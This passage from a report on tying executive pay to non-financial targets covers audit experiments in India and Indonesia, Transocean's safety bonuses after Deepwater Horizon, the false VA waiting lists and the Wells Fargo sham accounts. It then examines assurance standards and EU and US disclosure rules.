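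Olken also tried to get villagers to do the checking. His team sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40%. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials did not fall. Villagers had a personal interest in the wages owed to them, while the loss of materials such as gravel was shared by the whole village. Because most of the money went on materials, the total amount missing barely changed.

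*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a draft paper that builds on Olken's experiment, reaches a different conclusion about the villagers. It finds that where no audit was due, Olken's invitations and the comment forms sent with some of them substantially reduced missing spending. The effect disappeared in villages that expected an audit, perhaps because people saw less need to check for themselves. Safety representatives at a company could similarly become less watchful once an accounting firm has signed off on the injury register.

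The chance of an audit may be enough to have an effect. In *Crushing Corruption* (Conner, 2007), Olken said that a letter announcing a 20% chance of an audit would make grant recipients more accountable. He had not tested this, but the results in Gujarat, where auditors knew that the colleges would recheck 20% of their readings, make it more plausible.

### Pay for attendance and pay for exam results

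Unlike the plants and the village officials, the teachers studied in *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2010) earned bonuses for good figures. They worked for Seva Mandir, a charity that runs one-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan. Before the trial, they were absent 44% of the time, and a school was closed whenever its teacher was away.

Seva Mandir gave the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools a camera with a tamper-proof date and clock. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children. A teacher who attended for d days in a month, where d was at least ten, earned

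500 + 50 × (d − 10) rupees.

Teachers who attended for fewer than ten days in a month earned 500 rupees, and those who attended for twenty earned 1,000, the same as the flat monthly salary in the 56 comparison schools. Over 30 months, teachers with cameras were absent 21% of the time, compared with 42% in the comparison schools. These figures come from separate, unannounced monthly visits, so they don't depend on the photographs that determined pay.

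Attendance is a narrow measure, and a teacher could have earned full pay by sitting in front of eight children and doing nothing. But the visitors found that when a school was open, teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching as the others. Their pupils got more days of lessons and scored 0.17 standard deviations higher in tests after a year. Duflo and colleagues infer that the hard part of the job was coming to school, and that teaching took little extra effort once they were there. Rewarding attendance therefore did not lead teachers to neglect the rest of their work.

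The cameras and the new pay arrived together, so the trial alone can't separate the effect of money from that of daily monitoring. The researchers used the shape of the pay scale to separate them. A teacher who had attended for only three days by late in the month could no longer earn more than 500 rupees, so working another day would not raise her pay until the next month began. Teachers in this position worked significantly more when the new month started. A statistical model fitted to these changes in attendance also predicted attendance in the comparison schools well, which suggests that money explains the whole difference. The same model implies that Seva Mandir could have had the same attendance for 22% less by starting the bonus at 21 days and paying 75 rupees a day.

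Exam results were a less successful basis for pay in Kenya. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer studied a scheme there that rewarded teachers for their pupils' scores, and reported in 2010 that scores rose while the rewards were on offer but the gains did not last. Teachers may have coached pupils for the exam without teaching them much they would remember, and recording the scores accurately would not have prevented this.

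Studies of pay based on exams have had mixed results. Duflo and colleagues cite the Kenyan study by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer as a warning, along with a study by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt that found outright cheating, but they also cite two studies of similar schemes with very positive results. The results probably depend a great deal on what the exam covers and how easily teachers can prepare pupils for it without teaching the rest of the subject.

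### Goals and false reports in the laboratory

In a study published in 2004, Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma asked volunteers to make words from sets of letters and report their own scores. People who had missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than people told simply to do their best, even when reaching the goal earned them no money. The effect was strongest among those who had only just fallen short.

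A word game is weak evidence of how often executives lie, since the volunteers had no careers to lose and little fear of exposure. But it suggests that a target can tempt people to falsify a result even if the bonus is small. The temptation is greatest just below a threshold, as in the injury example. The cluster of pollution readings just inside the legal limit in Gujarat fits this pattern, though the auditors there also had a commercial reason to please their clients.

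### From factories and schools to executives

Independent checks reduced false reporting in Gujarat and, to a lesser extent, in Java. They did not help with things that were not measured, such as who got the road-building jobs. The camera scheme worked well partly because the photographs were hard to fake and partly because the schools needed attendance most.

Executives have more influence over their own measures than anyone in these trials had. A teacher in Rajasthan could not shorten a valid school day from five hours to three, and a plant in Gujarat could not change the pollution limit. At ASML, the executive team reportedly chose the survey questions that will affect its own pay, and independent checks of the survey results can't correct for that choice.

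Strict checks may also be hard to impose on powerful people. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* notes that Seva Mandir had a freedom to experiment in its own schools that government schools lack. The research centre J-PAL warns that daily monitoring may be hard to introduce for state teachers, who have more political power. A chief executive who helps to choose new directors is in a stronger position than either group of teachers.

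As in the old system in Gujarat, the company whose figures are in question usually chooses and pays the auditor. Gujarat's 29% rate can't be assumed to apply to companies' safety or emissions figures, because auditors there often charged less than an honest audit cost, and a large accounting firm has a more valuable reputation to protect. A compensation committee could still copy much of the reform. It could select the auditor itself, fix the fee for several years so that it doesn't depend on the findings, and pay a second firm to recheck a fifth of the company's sites without notice. This would work for injuries or emissions, but not for scores that rest on the committee's own judgement.

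The teachers in Rajasthan also had a larger share of their pay at stake. Their pay could range from half the flat salary to 130% of it, whereas ESG targets in the annual bonus are worth about 2.5% of a typical S&P 500 chief executive's pay. The teachers' strong response is therefore a poor guide to how hard an executive would work to meet those targets.

Executives' shares can also give them a reason to falsify a result, even when the bonus is small. In the injury example, reporting a 12% cut instead of the true 8% earned the executive an extra $120,000. Suppose she also holds $10m in shares, and the true figure would lower the share price by 2%. Hiding it saves her another $200,000, for a total gain of $320,000. If exposure would cost her that gain and reduce the value of her shares by a further $1m, falsification pays on average as long as the chance of exposure is below about 24%. If she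 stood to gain only the bonus, that threshold would be about 11%. So a company whose share price depends on its safety record may need stronger checks than the bonus alone would require.

Accurate numbers changed behaviour most when someone was ready to act on them. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat risked losing their electricity, and some village heads in Java would soon face an election. If an auditor corrects an executive's result but the compensation committee uses its discretion to pay the full bonus anyway, the executive has little reason to report honestly the following year.

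## Investigations of targets that went wrong

The field experiments involved no chief executives, and pay disclosures contain only what companies choose to publish. Official and board-commissioned investigators can find out more because they obtain internal memos, raw records and interviews. But they look into cases where something has gone badly wrong, so the cases in this section can show how pay tied to non-financial targets fails, but not how often it does.

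The targets failed in different ways in the three main cases. The drilling company Transocean paid its executives according to safety figures that were accurate but barely reflected a catastrophe. Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs recorded false waiting times. Employees of the bank Wells Fargo opened real accounts that customers had not asked for.

### Transocean's "best year"

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a Transocean rig drilling the Macondo well for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees, and led to the largest offshore oil spill in US history.

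A year later, Transocean reported its executives' 2010 bonuses in its proxy statement. It also told shareholders that, measured by its two safety statistics, 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called this the corporate public relations blunder of the year. gCaptain reported that the company soon said it regretted the "insensitive" wording.

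A quarter of each executive's target bonus depended on safety, divided equally between two measures:

injury rate = recorded injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

severity score = severity points × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. An injury counted if it needed more than minor first aid. Severity points reflected the harm an incident could have caused, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. For a dropped tool, for example, the points depended on its weight and the height it fell from.

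Both measures used the same payout scale. Meeting the target paid 100%, beating it by 10% paid 150%, and beating it by 20% paid 200%. Missing it by 10% paid 75%, and missing it by 20% paid 50%. Payouts rose linearly between those points, and missing the target by more than 20% paid nothing.

The injury rate was 0.74 against a target of 0.73, for a payout of 95.2% of the target amount. The severity score was 35.35 against a target of 38.0, which was 7% better than the target, for a payout of 134.8%. The two payouts averaged 115%, so the formula awarded more than the full target amount for safety in the year of the explosion.

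The next table reconstructs the whole bonus from Transocean's amended annual report. The last two columns show how much each measure added, as a percentage of the target bonus.

| Measure | Weight | Result in 2010 | By formula | As paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 12.5% | Slightly worse than target | 11.9 | 0 |
| Severity score | 12.5% | 7% better than target | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Cash flow measure | 50% | $226m; target $1.05bn | 0 | 0 |
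| Cost of new rigs | 10% | $793m; target $685m | 0 | 0 |
| New computer system | 15% | Early, with high uptime and staff trained | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 56.8 | 44.8 |

(Transocean gives the payout for the computer system as 173%, but its own scale produces 187%, and only the higher figure leads to the 44.8% it paid.)

The executives earned more for installing a computer system than for safety, but safety made up over a third of what they received. The compensation committee overrode the formula and set the injuries figure in the last column to zero.

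### What nine deaths did to the formula

Transocean's employees worked about 40.4 million hours in 2010, so an injury rate of 0.74 means roughly 150 recorded injuries. That total includes the nine deaths, each of which counts the same as a cut that needs stitches.

The severity score gave deaths more weight, but it averaged them over the whole fleet. Transocean (2011) disclosed in a May letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the Deepwater Horizon's own score for the year was 677.7, about 19 times the fleet's. But the rig worked only 113,032 hours before it was lost, less than 0.3% of the fleet's total. The nine deaths, at 30 points each, added 270 points to a fleet total of 7,133.

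If the nine employees had survived unhurt and the other figures had stayed the same, the injury rate would have been about 0.70, for a payout of 121%, and the severity score about 34.0, for a payout of 152%. The deaths reduced each executive's bonus by about 5.4% of the target amount. For the chief executive, Steven Newman, whose safety bonus under the formula was $239,232, the reduction was about $45,000, or $5,000 for each death.

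The severity score left out the two victims who worked for other companies, and neither measure covered the oil spill. The scale also stopped at 30 points for a potential death, even for an event that could kill everyone on board.

The claim of a "best year" was partly true, since the injury rate had nearly halved, from 1.39 in 2000 to 0.74. But the severity score had been lower in both 2007 (32.8) and 2008 (34.0). Transocean explained that from 2009 it no longer allowed for mitigating factors, and that the 2008 score would have been about 43.5 under the new method. It gave no recalculated score for 2007. The nine deaths equalled the company's highest total since 2000.

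SEC staff asked Transocean several times to justify the claim, and in June they asked it to publish a comparison between the Deepwater Horizon and the other rigs (SEC, 2011). In August, Transocean (2011) proposed amended text that dropped "best year" and said only that the company had lowered both statistics across its fleet.

Rig managers assigned the severity points using a company calculator, and Transocean had a process for reviewing their decisions. Its letter doesn't mention any outside check. An audit might have found mistakes in individual scores, but even with every score correct, the explosion would have been a small part of the total.

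### Why the committee still paid

The proxy statement said that a death "may override" the safety measure. The committee had used this power in each of the two previous years, as the table shows.

| Year | Employee deaths | Safety payout | Whole bonus, as a share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | 0% | 87.4% on average |
| 2009 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 2010 | 9 | 67.4% | 44.8% |

In 2010 the committee cancelled only the half of the safety bonus that depended on the injury rate, as Newman himself had proposed. That half would have paid 95.2%, while the other half paid 134.8%. Seven current and former executives together received $382,894 for safety instead of $657,206.

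SEC staff asked why 11 deaths in 2010 had led to a smaller cut than four in 2009. Transocean replied that the 2009 deaths had occurred within a short period in four different regions, and that both safety statistics had improved in 2010. The first point has some merit, since four separate accidents look less like bad luck than one, but a single explosion can expose management failures that are just as serious. The second point relies on the same averages in which the explosion had not shown up.

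The committee would have had no such choice under a gate that cancelled the safety bonus if any employee died, and the total payout would have fallen to 28% of target.

After the public outcry, Transocean's senior executives said they would donate their 2010 safety bonuses to a memorial fund for the victims' families, which was a voluntary gift rather than a clawback.

### Texas City and two kinds of safety

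A similar accident had already happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion on 23 March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reports that BP's chief executive had praised the refinery for its "best year ever" in 2004 because few workers had been injured. In the same year, audits, equipment reviews and incident investigations had identified serious hazards that the refinery failed to correct.

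At the board's urging, BP set up and paid for an independent panel of 11 members under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguishes personal safety (preventing slips, falls and similar accidents to individual workers) from process safety (keeping flammable, toxic or high-pressure material under control). BP had improved its personal safety a good deal. The panel concluded that BP had mistakenly taken its falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*).

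Injury rates are a poor measure of explosion risk because, as in the earlier refinery example, everyday injuries and explosions have different causes. A refinery can postpone inspections for years before anything explodes, while its injury rate keeps falling.

The Chemical Safety Board lists other sites that had serious accidents despite good injury records. A Phillips chemical plant had operated for several million working hours without an injury that kept anyone off work before explosions there killed 23 people in 1989. The Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, won a national safety award a few weeks before a fire and explosion killed seven workers in 2010. The refiners' association that gave the award relied entirely on injury records at the time.

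This list shows that a low injury rate doesn't rule out a disaster. It doesn't show that sites with low rates are more dangerous, or that the rate is useless as a predictor, because it leaves out sites with good records that had no disaster. The Baker Panel's evidence is stronger because the panel examined all five of BP's US refineries, including the four where the 2005 disaster did not happen. It found "material deficiencies" in their safety, as quoted by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

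### A better measure on the same rig

When the Deepwater Horizon exploded, visiting executives were on board, partly to celebrate the rig's low injury rate. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean both measured and rewarded personal safety but gave process safety less attention. BP's 2009 safety report for the Gulf of Mexico had lines for overdue inspections and for assessments of major accident risk, but gave no numbers for either.

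Yet Transocean already collected a statistic much more closely related to the risk of a blowout. A "kick" is an unplanned flow of fluid from the rock into the well, and it can lead to a blowout if the crew fails to stop it. Transocean recorded how much fluid had entered before the crew noticed. In 2009, its crews detected 84% of kicks before they reached 20 barrels.

On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the explosion, the Macondo well had a kick that went unnoticed for about 30 minutes and reached 35 barrels. BP required its staff to enter such events in its incident reporting system, but nobody entered this one. The BP manager responsible for the well later said he had not known about the requirement. Transocean's report on the kick proposed no corrective action, and neither company connected the kick with slow responses on other Transocean rigs.

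A bonus based on how quickly crews detect kicks would have been better aligned with the company's goals than one based on injuries. It would also have been noisier, since a rig may have only a few kicks a year, and it would have given crews a reason not to report kicks they detected late. An auditor could have limited this by checking reports against the rig's instruments, which recorded the flow whether or not anyone filed a report.

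### The waiting lists in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. In the years before 2014, it aimed to give new patients an appointment within 14 days, and it included waiting times in the appraisals that helped determine hospital managers' bonuses and pay rises.

The department counted the wait from the patient's "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen. The clerk who booked the appointment entered that date. A veteran who rang on 1 March and asked for the first available appointment might be given 1 June, a wait of 92 days. If the clerk entered 1 June as his desired date, the computer would record a wait of zero.

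Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs in Phoenix, Arizona, kept many new patients off the official electronic waiting list and left their names on printouts and other unofficial lists, so their recorded wait did not begin. In its final report of August 2014, the department's Inspector General counted about 1,400 veterans on the official list and more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it.

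The Inspector General's interim report, published that May, had compared recorded and actual waits for a sample of 226 new patients.

| First primary care appointment | According to Phoenix | According to the Inspector General |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |

The interim report also found that the managers in Phoenix had greatly understated waiting times in the achievements they listed for their 2013 appraisals.

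News reports had alleged that dozens of patients died while waiting. The Inspector General's staff reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. The staff could not establish that the delays had caused those deaths.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had warned in December 2012, more than a year before the scandal, that the reported waiting times were unreliable. Its staff had visited four medical centres and watched clerks book appointments. Employees at one clinic admitted changing the desired dates so that waits would fall within the department's goals. The department had circulated a memo describing such tricks in 2010, and the Inspector General had published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005.

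The checkers had done their job, but the department kept using the figures in appraisals. The auditors could recommend clearer rules and better training but could not block a bonus. This is similar to the results of the experiments in Gujarat and Java, where accurate figures made the most difference when someone was prepared to act on them.

In May 2014 the department announced that it was rescinding the Phoenix director's latest bonus, a small sum of about $8,500. It dismissed her later that year, and an administrative judge upheld the dismissal because of gifts she had failed to disclose, not because of the waiting lists. The clerks who entered the dates had even less to gain from her bonus. In a national review that year, 13% of scheduling staff said they had been told to enter a date different from the one the patient had asked for. A manager's target can therefore lead to false records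 even if the manager never enters the data and the staff who do are not paid for the result.

Congress responded in August 2014 with a law that barred the department from using waiting times to decide performance awards for hospital directors and certain other managers. The department could still measure waits, and clerks had less reason to falsify the records, but managers also lost a financial reason to shorten the waits.

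### Wells Fargo's product counts

Wells Fargo measured success in retail banking partly by "cross-selling", the number of its products each customer household used. It set sales goals for its branches, and employees who missed them could lose bonuses, promotions or their jobs. Cross-selling also affected executive pay. In its proxy statements, the bank explained the bonuses of Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, partly by citing cross-selling among her achievements.

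Many employees met their goals by opening accounts or ordering cards without the customer's permission. Some briefly moved a customer's money into a new account to make it look as though the customer was using it. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185m to settle claims by regulators and the city of Los Angeles, and disclosed that it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices in roughly five years. Consultants had examined about 93 million accounts and identified about 2.1 million, just over 2%, that customers might not have authorised. A later review covering more years raised the number to about 3.5 million.

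The bank's independent directors published their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017, after lawyers interviewed 100 people. It blames the sales goals, managers' pressure on staff, and a corporate structure that left the retail bank largely to supervise itself. One limitation is that the directors were investigating a failure under their own board. The report criticizes Tolstedt most, and her lawyers rejected its conclusions. But much of its account rests on documents written long before the scandal.

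In a 2004 memo, Wells Fargo's own investigators reported 63 cases of sales gaming in 2000 and said they expected 680 in 2004. They warned that employees felt unable to meet their sales goals without cheating and feared for their jobs if they missed them. The investigators recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals, but it kept sales goals for retail staff until 2016.

### How the checks missed the pattern

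Several departments at Wells Fargo knew about the cheating, but each dealt only with the part it was responsible for. Investigators determined whether a particular employee had broken the rules. The personnel department handled the dismissals and had plenty of data on them, but had no way to bring the cases together. The lawyers considered the likely cost of lawsuits and fines, which they expected to be modest. Internal auditors tested whether the procedures for catching and punishing offenders worked and generally found that they did, but did not see it as their job to ask why there were so many offenders.

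Senior managers were reassured by the same numbers. The bank was dismissing about 1% of its retail staff a year for sales offences, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only the employees the bank caught. Steady dismissals over many years also suggest that something kept producing new offenders, because the bank would soon have removed a few dishonest employees.

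The board received even less information. In May 2015 managers told its risk committee that the bank had dismissed 230 employees. According to the report, directors did not learn the total, 5,300, until the bank announced the settlement in 2016.

Wells Fargo's board took back far more pay than anyone did in the other cases. It cancelled about $41m of Stumpf's unvested shares and later recovered about $28m he had already been paid. Tolstedt lost about $19m in unvested shares and $47m in share options. Including reductions in other executives' pay, the total came to more than $180m.

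The executives had not yet received most of this money, so the company could withhold it. Deferring pay therefore gave the board much of its power to act. The executives lost the money years after the 2004 memo, and only after the settlement had made the scandal public.

### Which of these failures an audit would have caught

The Transocean case is discouraging for auditors because the main figures were probably right. A more careful check of the injury register could even have raised the safety bonus, if it had shown that some rig managers scored minor incidents too harshly. The committee erred in choosing the measures and averaging them across the fleet. Publishing each rig's score would have helped, since a score of 677.7 is hard to overlook, but Transocean disclosed that figure only after the SEC asked about it.

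An auditor in Phoenix could have found the false waiting times, but only by looking beyond the scheduling system. The reported waits were calculated from the desired dates in that system, so comparing the two would have shown no discrepancy. The Inspector General compared the desired dates with evidence of when patients had first sought an appointment. As with unrecorded injuries, people missing from the waiting list altogether would have shown up only in a separate record, such as new enrolments.

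Whether an audit would have caught the sham accounts at Wells Fargo depends on how the measure was defined. The accounts existed, so a count of "accounts opened" was accurate. Many would not have qualified as "accounts that customers asked for", and an auditor applying that definition could have discovered this by contacting customers. With 2% of accounts unauthorised, a random sample of 300 would contain six on average, with about a 0.2% chance of containing none. The test would have been cheap compared with the $185m settlement. It would not have been fully accurate, because some customers would have forgotten accounts they had agreed to.

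Even that audit's results would have had to go to someone independent of the retail bank. The investigators' memo had described the problem 12 years before the settlement, and the bank had kept the goals.

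## Assurance standards, disclosure law and what auditors sign

Managers at Phoenix and Wells Fargo had collected bonuses for years before investigators arrived. A compensation committee can hire an assurance practitioner to give an outside opinion before it pays, but none of the EU, the US and the UK requires it to get one for that purpose. Companies that buy assurance usually do so for a sustainability report, and the committee then uses the figure from that report. A figure that is accurate enough for the report's readers may be too imprecise to set someone's bonus.

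### Which standard applies

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that most large accounting firms follow outside the United States. The current version of its general standard for non-financial information is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). Firms can use it to give either limited or reasonable assurance on a broad range of subjects, according to ICAEW's *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)*. A firm could use it for an injury count or a customer survey.

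The IAASB's *ISSA 5000*, a newer standard, covers only sustainability information. It applies to information for periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, or to figures as at a specific date on or after that day, and practitioners may adopt it earlier. For a company whose financial year is the calendar year, the first full period is therefore 2027, as the assurance provider ERM points out. Most readers will not see a report under the new standard until 2028.

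ISSA 5000 applies to both mandatory and voluntary assurance. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025) explains that ISSA 5000 replaces the separate standard for greenhouse gas statements, while ISAE 3000 still applies to other non-financial information. A carbon or injury target will therefore normally fall under ISSA 5000. A cybersecurity target probably stays under ISAE 3000, unless the company reports it as sustainability information.

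Each country decides whether to adopt the standard. New Zealand issued its version in March 2026. XRB's *ISSA (NZ) 5000* (2026) says practitioners must use it for the emissions figures that New Zealand law requires companies to have assured. The EU is preparing its own standard.

### From criteria to conclusion

Suppose a company reports that its direct emissions fell by 12%, from 1,000,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide to 880,000. Its chief executive has a target bonus of $200,000 tied to the cut. Under the same payout scale as in the injury example, the reported figure earns her $280,000.

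The practitioner starts with the criteria, the rules for turning what happened into a number. For emissions, they cover which plants count, how to convert fuel into tonnes of carbon dioxide, and how to treat last year's total if the company has since sold a plant. ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and a practitioner should turn down a job if they aren't. This requirement excludes some absurd definitions but does little to ensure congruence, since a plain injury count would meet it.

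The next consideration is materiality, the size of error that could reasonably change the decisions of people who use the figure. The standards leave the threshold to judgement, and a common starting point is 5% of total emissions, which would be 44,000 tonnes here. An error of that size probably wouldn't matter to an investor comparing two steelmakers, but it might matter to a compensation committee.

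The practitioner then follows a few fuel deliveries through the company's systems, from the meter to the published total, to see where someone could change a reading and whether anyone would notice. If the controls are good and worked all year, the practitioner can rely on them and test fewer records, but needs a larger sample if a plant manager can overwrite the meter data.

As with the injury register, the more important sample comes from outside the company's own records, in this case from the fuel suppliers' statements, because an executive with a carbon target would benefit if deliveries were left out.

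Suppose the practitioner tests records covering 100,000 tonnes and finds that the company missed another 2,000. If the rest of the records are equally bad, the company has missed about 17,600 tonnes in all. The practitioner will ask the company to correct the figure. If the company refuses, the practitioner can still issue a clean report, since 17,600 tonnes is well below the 44,000-tonne threshold. But the true cut would be 10.2%, and the executive would receive about $70,000 too much. The committee will find out only if it asks for the list of uncorrected errors.

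The table shows what the executive would earn if the committee corrected the 12% for this error or for any one of three other problems.

| What lies behind the reported 12% cut | Corrected cut | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing wrong | 12.0% | $280,000 |
| The company used 3.10 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of fuel this year and 3.15 last year | 10.6% | $223,000 |
| Missing fuel worth 17,600 tonnes | 10.2% | $210,000 |
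| An understatement of 44,000 tonnes, right at the materiality threshold | 7.6% | $152,000 |
| The company sold a plant that emitted 60,000 tonnes last year | 6.4% | $128,000 |

The sold plant makes the largest difference, but it isn't an error if the criteria leave last year's total unchanged. A committee should therefore read the criteria before the year begins, when it can still change them without knowing who will benefit.

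The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) offers eight models for the report a practitioner signs, some with a clean conclusion and some with a modified one. In a modified conclusion, the practitioner might accept the total except for one plant where the meters failed, state that the whole figure is wrong, or decline to conclude anything for lack of evidence. Few bonus formulas cover these cases, so a committee that hasn't decided in advance how to treat them will have to do so when the executive's payment is due.

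### Limited and reasonable assurance on the same tonnes

Both levels of assurance can cover the same 880,000 tonnes. They differ mainly in how much evidence the practitioner collects.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical evidence | Questions to staff, and comparisons of emissions with output, fuel spending and last year's figure | The same, plus tests of controls, visits to plants and samples traced to meters and invoices |
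| Conclusion | Nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong | In the practitioner's opinion, the figure is right in all material respects |
| Material error | 44,000 tonnes | 44,000 tonnes |

In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner may notice that emissions fell by 12% while output fell by only 3%, and ask why. If the company says it installed new burners and can show the purchase order, the practitioner may reasonably stop there. If the answer makes no sense, the standards require further work until the doubt is resolved. This approach catches large, clumsy errors quite well, but it is poor at catching a small understatement spread evenly over a dozen plants, because emissions per unit of output move by a few per cent in an ordinary year.

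Sampling shows what the extra work buys. If a proportion p of the fuel records leave something out, the chance that a random sample of n records contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 3% of records are faulty, an auditor who checks 25 has a 53% chance of finding at least one faulty record, and would need to check 99 to raise that chance to 95%. Neither standard sets a sample size, and a limited engagement may involve very little sampling of this kind.

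Reasonable assurance makes the practitioner more likely to find a material error, but it doesn't change how big an error has to be to count as material (last row of the table). A committee could pay for reasonable assurance and still not know whether the reported figure is off by 40,000 tonnes.

It could ask for a tighter threshold. On the steep part of this payout scale, 10,000 tonnes are worth $40,000, so getting the payment right to within $10,000 requires measuring emissions to within 2,500 tonnes, or about 0.3%. Many fuel meters aren't that accurate. It would be cheaper to flatten the payout scale so that an ordinary error changes the payment less.

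### The EU after the Omnibus

EU law comes closest to requiring assurance of the numbers behind executive pay. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires large companies to publish a sustainability statement and have it assured. The statement must disclose sustainability-linked incentive schemes for board members and top management. Under the first detailed reporting standards, from 2023, companies also report the proportion of variable pay that depends on sustainability targets.

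In 2026 the EU cut these rules back through the Omnibus I directive, which took effect on 18 March. Member states have until 19 March 2027 to put the reporting changes into national law. According to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026), the CSRD now covers only EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450m of turnover. It previously covered listed companies and any company that met two of three tests, according to Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*: 250 employees, €50m of turnover and a €25m balance sheet.

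Greenstep's *CSRD and Omnibus* estimates that about 80% of the companies that previously had to report no longer do. Anyone studying executive pay loses a smaller share of the useful reports, because non-financial targets are most common at the largest companies, most of which must still report.

The change to the level of assurance may matter more. The original directive expected companies to begin with limited assurance and allowed for a later move to reasonable assurance. Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized* reports that this move will no longer happen. Limited assurance stays compulsory, and the European Commission has until 1 July 2027 to adopt a standard for it, according to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet* (2026). Until it does, practitioners can use guidelines that the EU's audit supervisors issued in September 2024. A committee that wants reasonable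 assurance on the figures behind a bonus will have to request and pay for it.

The Omnibus also makes some measures harder to check. *Omnibus package*, from Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, describes a cap that limits the data large companies can demand from smaller suppliers to the contents of a voluntary reporting standard. A company that pays its executives to cut supply-chain emissions may therefore have to rely more on estimates, and a new estimation method can lower reported emissions even when actual emissions haven't fallen.

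The EU also dropped its plan for industry-specific reporting standards. Such standards might have given refineries a common measure of process safety, which BP lacked before Texas City. The Commission was due to adopt a revised set of general standards by 18 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Omnibus I Directive published*.

Executive pay is reported in a separate document. Under the Shareholder Rights Directive, which applies to listed companies of any size, the pay policy must state the financial and non-financial criteria for variable pay and the methods for judging whether executives met them. A yearly remuneration report then shows how the company applied the criteria. But the directive requires the auditor only to check that the report contains the required information. So an EU company can have limited assurance on its emissions figure and an auditor's check that its remuneration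 report is complete, even though nobody outside the company has confirmed that it used the emissions figure correctly to calculate pay.

### What US companies must disclose

US companies must publish far more about how they pay their executives than about how they measured a non-financial result. Since 2022, the "pay-versus-performance" rule has required most of them to report executives' pay alongside shareholder return, net income and one other measure that the company considers its most important. JD Supra's *SEC Finalizes Pay Versus Performance* explains that this last measure must be financial.

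Companies can include non-financial measures only in a separate list of their three to seven most important measures. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Pay Versus Performance* notes that including them is optional and that the rule doesn't require companies to describe any measure on the list. A company can list "safety" without explaining it. Readers must look for the target and the result in the longer discussion of pay elsewhere in the proxy statement. They may find neither, and they will rarely find out who checked the result.

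On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed the largest rewrite of pay disclosure since 2006, which may reduce even these requirements. Disclosure would cover only the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of typically five or more executives. Three required topics would replace the current list of 15 example topics in the pay discussion. The pay-versus-performance disclosure would compare pay with shareholder return alone, over three years, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules*. The optional list of non-financial measures would presumably disappear along with the other measures.

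Reducing the number of executives whose pay companies must disclose would leave out some of the people closest to the results. Wells Fargo's proxy statements covered Carrie Tolstedt, the head of its retail bank, because she was among the best-paid executives. Under the proposal, the bank could have left her out. Companies could still include other executives voluntarily, and in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), Morrison Foerster expects some investors to ask for this.

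The proposal also relies more on companies' own judgement of what is material to investors. They would still have to explain the material elements of pay and how they arrived at the amounts. But a company could fairly easily decide that ESG targets worth about 2.5% of its chief executive's pay are immaterial. The standard form that Badawi and Bartlett proposed would have given companies less discretion to do so.

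The proposal has some merit for readers, because one new table would follow each share award from grant to vesting, which investors of all kinds have complained they can't do now. Companies would also have to show how any measure that departs from accounting rules, such as an adjusted profit figure, relates to the audited accounts, according to Legal 500's *SEC Executive Pay Disclosure Overhaul* (2026), but no comparable requirement would apply to an adjusted injury rate.

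None of this is law yet. The current rules apply to proxy statements in 2027. If the SEC adopts the changes in 2027, companies could use them from 2028 and would have to from 2029. A separate proposal from May 2026 would exempt many smaller companies from pay-versus-performance disclosure and from the shareholder vote on pay, according to Davis Polk's *SEC proposes to significantly reduce executive compensation disclosure for many public companies*. It would leave disclosure by the largest companies unchanged, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Changes* (2026), and the SEC could adopt it by the end of 2026.

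### The US clawback rule and its gap

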